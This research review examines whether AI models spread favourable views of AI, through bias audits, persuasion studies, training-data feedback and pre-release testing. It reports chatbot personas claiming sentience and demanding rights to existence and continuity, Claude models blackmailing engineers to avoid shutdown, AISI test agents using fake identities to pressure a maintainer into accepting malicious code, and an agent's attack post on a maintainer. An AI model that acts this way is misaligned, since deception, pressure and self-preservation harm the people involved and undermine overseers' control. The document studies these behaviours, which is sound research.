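The published scores don't show that commercial models are more favourable to AGI than open-source ones. In *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, Bojić recalls a student at a lecture who thought they were, but GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard average 3.74 and the other four models average 3.79. GPT-4, from OpenAI, whose stated mission is to build AGI, scored highest, but a small open model from the French company Mistral scored almost the same, at 4.11. Bojić himself says that the study did not demonstrate deliberate manipulation.

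In *Assessing the Impact of the European AI Act on Innovation Dynamics*, Nizza asked Llama, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about the European Union's AI law, which sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. The models disagreed, with Llama and ChatGPT raising the concern that the law would stifle innovation.

This doesn't show that the models were biased. Many people share the concern, and asking about a law's effect on innovation is likely to prompt it. A better test would be to ask the same models about equally strict rules for medicines or aircraft. If they raised concerns about innovation only when the rules applied to AI, ordinary caution about regulation would be a much less plausible explanation.

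No known audit covers how models answer questions about a pause in AI development or legal rights for AI systems. The results on careers and salaries can't show this, since a model that recommends AI to every student might still recommend caution when asked about a pause.

### Do ordinary answers change minds?

A bias in a model's answers matters only if the answers influence someone. Default influence is the effect of ordinary answers, when nobody has asked the model to change anyone's mind. The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters don't show whether ordinary answers have such an effect, because the AI had instructions to persuade.

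There is some evidence that language models can influence people's opinions by default. Shu, Karell and colleagues at Yale found in a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* that ordinary AI-written summaries of historical events can shift readers' opinions. In a study in *Science Advances*, about 2,500 people wrote about social issues with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their views moved towards that side, and warning them about the bias didn't help. This second study is a less direct test of default influence because the researchers chose the slant, but the participants had only wanted help with their writing.

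Other warnings may work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its general warning told people that language models can present information selectively and that someone may have instructed the models to persuade. A more specific warning also identified the side the AI had been told to argue for.

The specific warning would be hard to use against default influence, because whoever writes it has to know which way the model leans. When nobody has instructed the model, only an audit can reveal that. For example, Trabelsi and colleagues' results would justify a warning about salary estimates for AI jobs, but nobody has the evidence to write one about a pause in AI development.

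People can also be impressed by an AI's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after discussing it with a chatbot, another person or nobody. The chatbots gave more facts and stated opinions more often than the human advisers did. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

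In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, by contrast, people gave more after talking to an AI that was trying to raise money. That aim may explain the difference. If so, an everyday assistant with a mild preference for AI will have less effect than the persuasion experiments suggest, at least on what people do with their money.

None of these experiments on default influence was about AI. They show that ordinary or lightly slanted answers can sometimes change opinions about history and social issues, while the audits show that ordinary answers about jobs and courses lean towards AI. Trabelsi and colleagues didn't test whether answers that lean towards AI change people's decisions, but suggest this for future research.

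We can't combine the two sets of results to work out whether the higher salary estimate affects which courses students apply for. A student who hears that an AI job pays 10% more than a similar one can check job advertisements or ask a parent, and may already have heard the same from a teacher. Or the student may never see another figure. Researchers could test this by giving students the same career advice with and without the higher estimate, and recording which courses they apply for.

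## Have AI systems already won people to their own cause?

People have campaigned on behalf of AI systems, and in August 2025 one campaign helped bring back a model that its maker had withdrawn. There is much less evidence that any system tried to win supporters. The known cases involve Reddit users who posted manifestos with their chatbots, ChatGPT users who campaigned to keep an old model, and software agents that pressured volunteers. None is known to have increased support for AI development in general.

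### Characters that ask people to spread them

In the spring of 2025, Reddit users began to announce that their chatbots had "awakened". In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) calls these chatbot characters Spiral Personas because their messages keep returning to spirals, recursion and their own awareness. She searched by hand through hundreds, if not thousands, of accounts, by her own estimate, and pieced together a typical history.

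Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few over the next few months, and suddenly many more at the start of April. In May, a typical user introduced the chatbot's character on Reddit with a long statement about its sentience. In June, the user and chatbot started a project. Some users shared "seeds", prompts that bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Some saved "spores", descriptions that let a particular character continue on another model. Others founded online communities, wrote manifestos they hoped would end up in future training data, or campaigned for AI rights. By July, chatbots were writing almost everything some of these users posted. Lopez notes that the timing varied a lot and that she arranged the stages partly to tell a clear story.

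The rights campaigns come closest to self-propagating persuasion. In CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (March 2026), Lopez updates her account and quotes an "AI Bill of Rights" from Reddit that demands a right to existence and a right to memory and continuity. If companies or governments granted these rights, the models that generated the demands would stay in service. She estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project of some kind, which is a high share given how much work a project takes.

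She traces the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Many people blamed the rise in cases on a late April update, which OpenAI rolled back because the answers were too flattering. But the rise began before that, so Lopez suspects an update on 27 March. Users also attributed the rise to a change on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but this too came slightly late to explain how it started.

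Lopez doesn't report how many cases she found. She cites a figure of 190 million daily ChatGPT users, so even 2,000 cases would be one in 95,000 users. The true number of cases could be much higher, because most people don't post their chats on Reddit, but her search can't show how much higher.

She also had no comparison group, which weakens the link to GPT-4o. According to another figure she cites, GPT-4o answered 65% of users' queries, so it would have accounted for about two-thirds of the ChatGPT cases even if it were no more prone to this behaviour than OpenAI's other models. Lopez also found that about half of the accounts she tracked had stopped posting about spirals since August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default. But many people drop a new interest within seven months, and we don't know how many of these users would have stopped without the change.

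Direct tests of the models give some support to the link with GPT-4o. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, one reviewer noted that GPT-4o had "claimed consciousness" and told the user to "stay with me". According to the notes on GPT-5, it calmed the user down in one conversation, but in another it redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence.

Chat logs show more clearly than Reddit posts how a chatbot sustains such a belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who presented articles and the views of people they knew as evidence against the chatbot's sentience. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and convinced the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. Another user came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide,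 and that they must therefore kill its employees. Belief in AI sentience can evidently turn people against the companies that build AI, as well as win support for AI.

### Parasites, altruists or role-players?

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms the user, usually by encouraging false beliefs. A parasite doesn't need intentions, and she thinks the pattern most likely arose without a plan and happens to perpetuate itself. She also considers whether the personas are something like friends in need of help, or a system's first clumsy attempt to gain control.

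The commenter nostalgebraist objected that these users sound more like people trying to help than like hosts. Someone who believes that a sentient being is in trouble, and that posting strange texts will help it, has a good reason to post them. If the belief is false, the posting is misguided altruism. The commenter compared Lopez's account to a description of Christians that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions what Christians believe.

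Lopez replied that it makes no difference whether the host consents, since an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling. She also thought many users acted out of an inflated sense of importance that the chatbots had given them. Another commenter suspected that such people already saw themselves as unrecognised geniuses and that the chatbots only reinforced this. Reddit histories can't settle the question, because they don't show what people privately thought of themselves before their first chat.

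The way people stop offers some support for nostalgebraist's view. According to Lopez, users most often stop believing because the chatbot tells too blatant a lie. She also quotes someone who had believed for six months that their ChatGPT persona might be conscious, until a newer Claude model challenged the persona's claims. When the user asked ChatGPT whether any of it had been real, it replied, "We were trying to please you." Lopez warns that this answer may itself have been an attempt to please. Still, the user gave up the cause along with the belief, as we would expect of a mistaken altruist.

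Other users may be role-playing. Anyone who pastes a seed into a chatbot is asking for a character that claims to be awake, and when Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half worked. Another commenter pointed out that language models often describe their awareness in phrases resembling internet horror fiction. A user who enjoys the story has no reason to say it is fiction, so a role-player's posts can look just like a believer's.

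It is also unclear how far the personas spread from person to person. Their themes are so alike that some users complained that others had stolen their ideas. Lopez thinks this suggests the themes arose independently, and she later found that GPT-4o would produce them without a seed. If they did arise independently, most users got the persona directly from the model, much as people caught mpox from animals in the 1980s, and the seeds added some further cases. Nobody has measured a reproduction number for the seeds.

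*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that develops Lopez's analogy, argues that the underlying idea, rather than the persona, reproduces, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A friendly persona therefore doesn't prove that the idea is harmless. The essay predicts that different strains will develop for different routes of transmission. Strains that depend on a long private relationship should be mild, because they need the user to stay well, while those that only need the user to post a manifesto can do more damage and still spread. Traits that help the idea spread, such as demands for AI rights, should outlast decorative ones such as spirals. If companies try to block the personas, subtler versions should appear within months. The essay also predicts that cases will increasingly be either very mild or very harmful.

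According to the essay, selection is weak if the personas still look much the same in late 2026. It is now late 2026, but no known study has made the comparison, and Lopez's figures are too rough to serve as a baseline. The essay also says the strains may take longer to diverge if few people are affected, so finding little change wouldn't clearly refute it.

A commenter on the essay offered a simpler explanation. Training text contains a lot of vaguely spiritual writing, which some people find extremely engaging. A model trained for engagement or approval would learn to produce more of it whenever a conversation turned spiritual. This would explain why so many users met similar personas, and it doesn't require assuming that anything was competing to reproduce.

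### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The clearest case of people defending an AI system is the campaign for GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model as an option. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and it did so on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained in the announcement that it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to adapt and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". By January, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

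*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model. One user wrote that their companion, Rui, was not himself without GPT-4o. About 13% of posts described relying on the model for work, for instance as a partner in a creative business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why the most vocal users objected, not how ChatGPT users in general felt.

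Some of the anger was about losing a choice. Of the posts that described the change in words like "forced" or "imposed", 52% also mentioned users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Only 31 posts used such language, so the 52% figure is imprecise. But the pattern suggests that some users would have protested over any tool they depended on if a company had taken it away without warning.

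In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could give two reasons. These figures are provisional because GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only how consistently models and one human sort the reasons, on a sample of 200.

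Most of the demands concerned how OpenAI treated its customers. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted the company to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and in 42% they wanted it to restore or maintain access to the model. Only 12% contained broader claims about rights and welfare, a category that covers people as well as AI.

The campaigners weren't promoting the AI industry either. They wanted OpenAI to keep an old model, and many disliked the newer one. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust". A petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which had promised to preserve its models' weights.

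### How attachment can protect a model without a plan

Lopez first thought that GPT-4o had found such a successful tactic by luck, but she later became less sure. An OpenAI employee known as roon had said that many of the messages asking for GPT-4o's return were "clearly written by 4o". If he was right, the model's words reached people at the company that was deciding what to do with it.

But people who use a chatbot every day are likely to have it write their complaints too. At the launch of GPT-5, according to Wu, OpenAI itself asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, and a user could just as easily have asked it to write a plea to be kept. To find out whether the model had encouraged people to save it, researchers would need the chats in which it drafted the messages, so they could check who first suggested writing to OpenAI. They could also ask GPT-4o for a letter in favour of its own retirement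 and check whether it wrote an equally good one.

Users can pressure a company to keep a model even if the model never encouraged them to and doesn't know that anyone plans to retire it. Training on approval can give a model a manner that people grow fond of. When the company withdraws the model, those people complain or threaten to cancel their subscriptions, and the company has to compare the cost of keeping it with the cost of losing them. For example, if an old model costs $1 million a month to run and a subscription costs $20 a month, keeping the model pays for itself when it prevents at least 50,000 cancellations.

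On this account, the protection lasts only while enough customers would cancel. As people get used to the replacement, fewer would cancel, however angry the remaining users are. This fits what happened to GPT-4o. The campaign kept the model in ChatGPT for about six months. Wu found that posting peaked around the final retirement in February 2026, but by then most users had stopped using it, and OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

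The campaign to keep GPT-4o may have had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have improved personalities and more ways to adjust their warmth. Some users went further and started building their own versions of GPT-4o, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). People's affection for one system thus influenced the design of others, which is the last step of the loop. However, the later models inherited a pleasant manner, not an argument for AI. OpenAI might also have made them warmer without the campaign, since it had other reasons to want satisfied customers.

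Such loyalty could be a problem if a company or government needed to withdraw a dangerous model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that there may be only a limited time to regulate such models before attachment becomes widespread. The GPT-4o campaign supports the researcher's warning, but it is weak evidence that the time to regulate is limited, because OpenAI was deciding about a product, not complying with a law, and it eventually retired the model despite the protests.

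### Agents that put pressure on people

AI agents have also tried to influence people to finish a task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test in which agents had access to the open internet and some of their safety filters were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a volunteer who helps maintain the project to approve the code, but the volunteer refused.

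AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use, because AISI had removed protections that the public versions have. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents used what it had left behind.

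Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. According to AISI, the agents did so because they kept looking for ways to complete a very difficult task. A mistake in the instructions sometimes made the task look impossible within the rules, but that can't be the full explanation, since some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI also can't say when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not characters in a test.

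The agent was trying to get some code approved, not to make AI more popular. A successful attack could even have damaged AI's reputation once people discovered it. The incident adds evidence of propensity to the persuasion experiments, since the agent chose to pressure a person without being asked. The pressure worked poorly, though AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

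An earlier dispute came closer to advocacy for AI. In early 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the popular charting tool matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. A post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. In *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, 404 Media quotes the post's complaint that Shambaugh had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

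That sounds like an argument for AI rights, but the agent's immediate aim was to get one contribution accepted. Like the goal-directed systems discussed earlier, an agent that needs access to a project has a reason to argue that AI deserves it, even if the agent doesn't want to help AI in general. If many agents made this argument and maintainers gave in, more projects would open up to AI as a side effect of thousands of separate tasks, even if nobody had planned it.

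It isn't certain how much of the attack was the agent's own doing. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports Shambaugh's view that the agent was fully autonomous. The person who ran it later said anonymously that they had set it up as a social experiment, so their instructions may have encouraged a confrontation. 404 Media calls it an "alleged" AI agent and notes that people had posed as AI on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

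The attack also reached far more people than the agent's website probably would have, because journalists wrote about it. But much of the reporting presented the post as a warning about AI, so its original message could have persuaded hardly anyone.

### How far each case got

The GPT-4o campaign came closest to completing the loop, although it spread loyalty to only one product. The Spiral Personas spread a message much closer to AI's own cause. Nobody has shown that this message changed a decision about AI, though the personas' users may have helped to save GPT-4o.

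| Case | Model output | Changed beliefs | Onward spread | Decisions about AI | Further systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spiral Personas** | Yes: claims of sentience and calls for AI rights | Yes for some users, but nobody knows how many | Yes, though most cases may come directly from the model | None shown | Some users moved personas to other models; no known effect on new ones |
| **GPT-4o campaign** | A warm manner, and perhaps some of the pleas | Attachment to one model | Yes, among at least 6,270 accounts | Yes: OpenAI restored the model for about six months | Partly: feedback shaped later models, and some users built their own versions |
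| **AISI's test agents** | Yes, but in favour of a piece of code | No: the maintainer refused | Only between agents | None | None |
| **Matplotlib dispute** | Yes: a complaint about the exclusion of AI agents | None shown | Through the press, often as a warning | None shown | None |

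## Can a model's story shape the models that come after it?

The users who campaigned for GPT-4o influenced later models by putting pressure on OpenAI. A model's output can also reach later models as training text, without changing anyone's mind. Experiments show that text about AI can change how a model behaves, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have traced odd habits in new models partly to model-written training text. But there is no known case of a favourable story about AI passing from one released model to the next.

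The loop needs the next model to give the same kind of answers as the last one, and training text could help with that. But this route can't replace the rest of the loop, because it brings in no money or votes.

A model's output can get into a later model's training in three ways. People publish text that a chatbot wrote, and a developer collects it with the rest of the web. Developers also deliberately train models on other models' output, for example in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". And some people publish text hoping that a developer will collect it, as with many of the spiral manifestos described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, though there is no evidence that this worked.

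### How much of the web does AI write?

Language models learn largely from web pages, many of which now contain text that AI wrote or edited. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained such text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

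Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, and the researchers corrected for them. Pages from before 2022 helped show how often the software wrongly flags human text, because they contained hardly any AI writing.

By contrast, a study by the firm Graphite found that AI's share of newly published English articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. Both results can be right, because if AI writes a steady half of new pages while old human pages disappear, its share of the whole web keeps rising.

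The 24% probably overstates how far models' opinions have spread. A page counts even if AI only tidied up a person's writing. About 79% of the increase since 2021 came from the least connected sites, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, and these sites probably publish little about AI. On the few hundred most central sites, the figure was 11.6%. No known study has measured how much of the text about AI comes from AI, which is the share that matters here.

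### Text about AI changes how models behave

The best evidence that such text matters comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which trained four language models from scratch. The models had the same design, and their training text differed only in its content about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% extra, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

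The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The extra documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not the second.

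| Training text | Questions covered by the extra documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary web text** | 45% | 40% |
| **Discussion of AI filtered out** | 31% | 22% |
| **Extra text about badly behaved AI** | 51% | 40% |
| **Extra text about well-behaved AI** | 9% | 6% |

The large effect of good examples extended to new situations, but the small effect of bad examples did not. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% might only mean the model had become less sure which option to choose.

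Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. After all four models had the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Contrary to what one might expect, the model trained on bad examples also ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later.

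Other language models wrote the extra documents, so model output did shape later models. But the researchers had thousands of documents written for each question, whereas someone who posts a manifesto adds a tiny amount of text to an enormous collection. The researchers also trained only small models, and only one of each kind.

Anthropic has found something similar in its own models. In tests with invented scenarios, Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to expectations about AI that the models picked up in pre-training, most likely from science fiction. The researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude and on model-written stories about AI systems that act admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories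 weren't specifically about blackmail.

That shows that stories can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because good stories could have helped whatever the cause. *Teaching Claude why*, a public summary from Anthropic, reports that models that started out better behaved than others remained so throughout later reinforcement learning. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic used invented documents to make models more or less likely to cheat their way to a high score in training, and these changes also often survived further training.

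All these experiments measured how models act, not how they talk about AI. A model might learn to praise AI even more easily than it learns to act differently, since it only has to repeat what its training text says. Stories that teach good behaviour could have this side effect, because they also portray AI as admirable. Anthropic checked for a related problem in Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, in case training it to be helpful had also given it too favourable a view of AI. When Anthropic asked the model to summarise mixtures of 30 articles and posts for and against AI, it mentioned both sides equally often. The test was small, and Anthropic ran it before the work on stories.

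### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, so the student can pick up opinions stated in them. If the teacher recommends AI careers, the student will learn to recommend them too. A developer could try to prevent this by deleting all the answers about AI, but that may not be enough.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard everything except the numbers and train a student on them, usually a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats. When asked its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than before.

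Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the student and teacher starting with the same weights. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. Training the student to match those numbers adjusts its weights and, because of the shared starting point, also moves its other tendencies towards the teacher's.

Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the conditions. One Qwen model, trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, but in only 12.9% when they removed the standard instructions it had been trained with. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of using the common, less compute-intensive method of adding a small set of new ones.

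In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got the effect even when they adjusted all the weights. The teacher and student didn't need the same starting point, although sharing one helped a great deal. When both began as the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their training text in a different order, only 19% of students did, typically by less than 1 point.

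These models were tiny, and a preference for an animal is a simple trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) notes that some traits transfer and others don't, for reasons that remain unclear. No known study has tested whether a favourable attitude to AI transfers.

If such an attitude did transfer in this hidden way, it would probably happen when a company uses one version of a model to train another version with the same origins. The effect should be much weaker in web text, which comes from many different models and people. It should also be weak when a company distils a rival's model without permission. This still happens, though Anthropic says it has reduced such copying of its models by more than 90%. But transfer between different models may not always be negligible. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that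 it is possible when the teacher's answers cover a wide range of subjects.

### Two cases outside the laboratory

The clearest known case of published transcripts affecting a later model involved Claude Opus 4. Researchers had published about 150,000 transcripts from experiments on an earlier Claude model. The experiments used a fictional story in which Jones Foods, a company that factory-farmed chickens, had helped train the model. The transcripts got into Claude Opus 4's pre-training data without the instructions that set out the story.

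An early version of the new model sometimes treated the fiction as true. When a tester used a format from the experiments to ask the model how it was, the model first wrote a note that it must put the interests of Jones Foods first, then gave an ordinary polite reply. Anthropic ran some small experiments and concluded that the transcripts were very unlikely to have affected the model's behaviour more broadly. Further training removed most, but not all, of the problem.

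The other case affected several released models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins in its metaphors. Its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced much of this to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In training, the scoring system meant to encourage this personality had tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures.

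The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it had used model-written answers as examples for further training. GPT-5.5 was never used with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many of them in the model's training examples. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It doesn't report how much of the increase came from the reused examples, so the scoring system could account for most of it.

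In both cases the inherited habit was strange enough for people to notice. A tendency to put AI at the top of career lists would be much harder to spot. So the lack of a known pro-AI case is some evidence that there are no large ones, but little evidence that there are no small ones.

### Would the effect last?

A slant could fade just because other text dilutes it. Suppose that each generation of models takes its attitude to AI from the average of its training text on the subject, and that the previous generation wrote 24% of that text. If one generation had an extra slant of 10 points, the next would inherit 2.4 points, and the one after that about 0.6.

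If something else, such as raters' preferences, added another 10 points to every generation, the slant would grow to only 10 ÷ (1 − 0.24), or about 13 points. On these assumptions, training text would make an existing slant about a third stronger but couldn't sustain it alone.

Real training isn't simple averaging, though. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, 1% of the text was enough to cause a large change because it was so closely related to the questions. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a habit, as it did with the goblins. A slant would grow on its own from one generation to the next only if training strengthened it more than dilution weakened it, and nobody has shown that this happens with attitudes to AI.

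Developers can also filter the text. OpenAI removed examples that contained the creature words, and Anthropic now adds identifying codes to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can leave them out. Neither method would work well against praise for AI, because no single word identifies it, and people who want their manifestos in the training data won't add a code that keeps them out. A developer who deleted all praise for AI would also lose a lot of sincere and accurate human writing.

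### What a developer could measure

A developer could settle much of this by training two models on data that differs only in the text about AI that earlier models probably wrote. The first model's data would include that text, and the second's would have the same amount of human writing about AI in its place. If the developer deleted the text without replacing it, any difference between the models might come only from the second having seen less text about AI.

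Both models would then answer the same questions about careers, investment and regulation. If the model trained on everything gave more positive answers about AI, that would suggest the model-written text was the cause. The developer would have to train several pairs, because two training runs can differ by chance. It would also have to test them before and after post-training to see whether post-training removes the difference. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing time on an H100, a widely used AI chip. A large AI company could easily afford that, but the text may not affect a small model as it would a large one.

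Testing whether a slant grows over time takes more than one pair of models. The developer would have to let the trained model write new text, train another model on a mixture that includes it, and repeat this several times. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that research on subliminal learning looks at a single round, while research on model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on model output, follows many. The multi-round method could also track attitudes to AI.

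Hidden traits need a different check, since people who read the training data wouldn't see them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, calculated how a teacher's output would change a student's weights and found that the changes were related to the trait they had given the teacher. This calculation might let developers check a dataset before using it, at least for a trait they already suspect.

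Outside researchers can't run these tests on most commercial models, because companies rarely share the training text. But they could compare matched models from an open family such as OLMo, whose developers publish the training text as well as the weights.

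## How can a model be tested for self-promotion before release?

A developer can look for self-promotion by asking the model matched questions, studying its conversations with people, having auditors search it for hidden aims, or examining the calculations that produce its answers. Matched questions are the best way to measure a bias that the developer already suspects. Audits could find a bias that nobody thought to ask about, but most of what is known about audits comes from tests in which researchers planted the bias.

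### Questions that change only who benefits

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question twice, changing only the beneficiary. A tester might ask how worthwhile it would be to subsidise AI research, and then ask the same about battery research. To test for self-preference, the tester could name the model in one version and a rival in the other, or its maker and a competitor. The job-title swap by Trabelsi and colleagues was a test of this kind.

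A gap between the two answers isn't necessarily a bias, because one subsidy may really be more worthwhile. The tester therefore puts the same questions to a panel of people and subtracts the panel's gap from the model's. The result is a difference in differences:

Excess = (model's rating of AI − model's rating of the alternative) − (panel's rating of AI − panel's rating of the alternative)

Suppose a model rates an AI subsidy 8 out of 10 and a matched subsidy 6, while the panel rates them 6 and 5. The excess is (8 − 6) − (6 − 5) = 1 point. Comparing only the ratings of the AI subsidy would give 2 points, but one of those reflects the model's higher ratings in general, since it also rates the matched subsidy a point higher than the panel does.

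The score can still mislead if the model uses more of the scale than people do. A model that doubles every gap would turn the panel's 1-point preference for AI into a 2-point preference, which gives an excess of 1 even if the model doesn't favor AI in particular. To check for this, a tester can include pairs that have nothing to do with AI, such as two kinds of farm subsidy. If the model exaggerates the panel's preferences just as much on those pairs, the excess isn't evidence of pro-AI bias.

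Research on brands suggests that the test should also vary how good the alternative is. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of chatbots that search the web, found that the same product page ranked lower under an invented brand name than under its real one. Rewriting the page to suit AI search didn't close the gap. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) also compared real and invented brands, but varied the quality of the products too. It found that the familiar name mattered only when the products looked equally good. When the invented brand had the better specifications, models chose the real one in only 1.7% to 4.6% of cases, depending on the type of product.

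If a preference for AI works the same way, it will matter more when the options are hard to compare. A buyer can often see that one product is faster or cheaper, but it is rarely obvious whether a subsidy for AI would do more good than one for batteries. A tester could measure the strength of the preference by improving the alternative until the model switches. If a model recommends an AI product until an equally good conventional one is 15% cheaper, its preference is worth 15% of the price.

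Testers also need to use the version of the model that the public will use. GPT-4o's preference for itself disappeared when Lehr and colleagues accessed it without OpenAI's hidden instructions, so a tester who checked only that version would have missed the preference. Lehr and colleagues add that safety tests rarely change what a model is told about its identity. Businesses routinely change this by giving another company's model their own name, so developers should repeat the questions under several names.

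Paired questions detect only the biases the tester thought to ask about. A model could rate both subsidies fairly and still bring up AI whenever someone asks about the future of farming. The ratings also don't show whether the model's answers would persuade anyone.

### Compared with whom?

The excess depends heavily on who sits on the panel, even when the model's answers stay the same. In this example, the model rates the two subsidies 8 and 6. A panel of technology investors might also rate them 8 and 6, which would reduce the excess to 0. A panel of people who distrust AI might rate them 4 and 5, which would raise it to 3.

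Probably no group is neutral about AI. AI researchers know the most about it, but many of them depend on it for their income. A random sample of the public has less of a personal stake, but many of them will know little about either subsidy, and their opinions will differ from country to country. A developer has to compare the model with some panel, but it can choose several before seeing the model's answers and publish the score against each. If the model's answers are more favourable to AI than even those of a panel of investors, the model is almost certainly biased.

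The models can also change the panel's answers. If chatbots persuaded the public to rate the AI subsidy 7 instead of 6, the panel's gap would grow to 2 points and the excess would fall to 0, even though the model was as biased as before. The test would therefore miss self-propagating persuasion that had succeeded. A developer could keep the first panel's answers as a fixed reference, but a fair opinion of AI subsidies in 2026 may be out of date by 2030 because the facts change too.

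Trabelsi and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing models with official records instead of people, which is possible only when a question has a recorded answer. They still had to decide which jobs counted as AI jobs, and gave this task to Qwen3.6-27B, one of the eleven models they were testing. An expert classified 200 of the job titles without seeing the model's labels and agreed with it on 190. When the researchers left that model out of the results, the gap between AI jobs and other jobs barely changed, from 7.52 to 7.71 percentage points. Both checks are worth repeating whenever one AI system helps to judge another.

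A panel of other AI models would be cheap but probably useless here. The models in that audit all leaned the same way, so much of the bias would cancel out.

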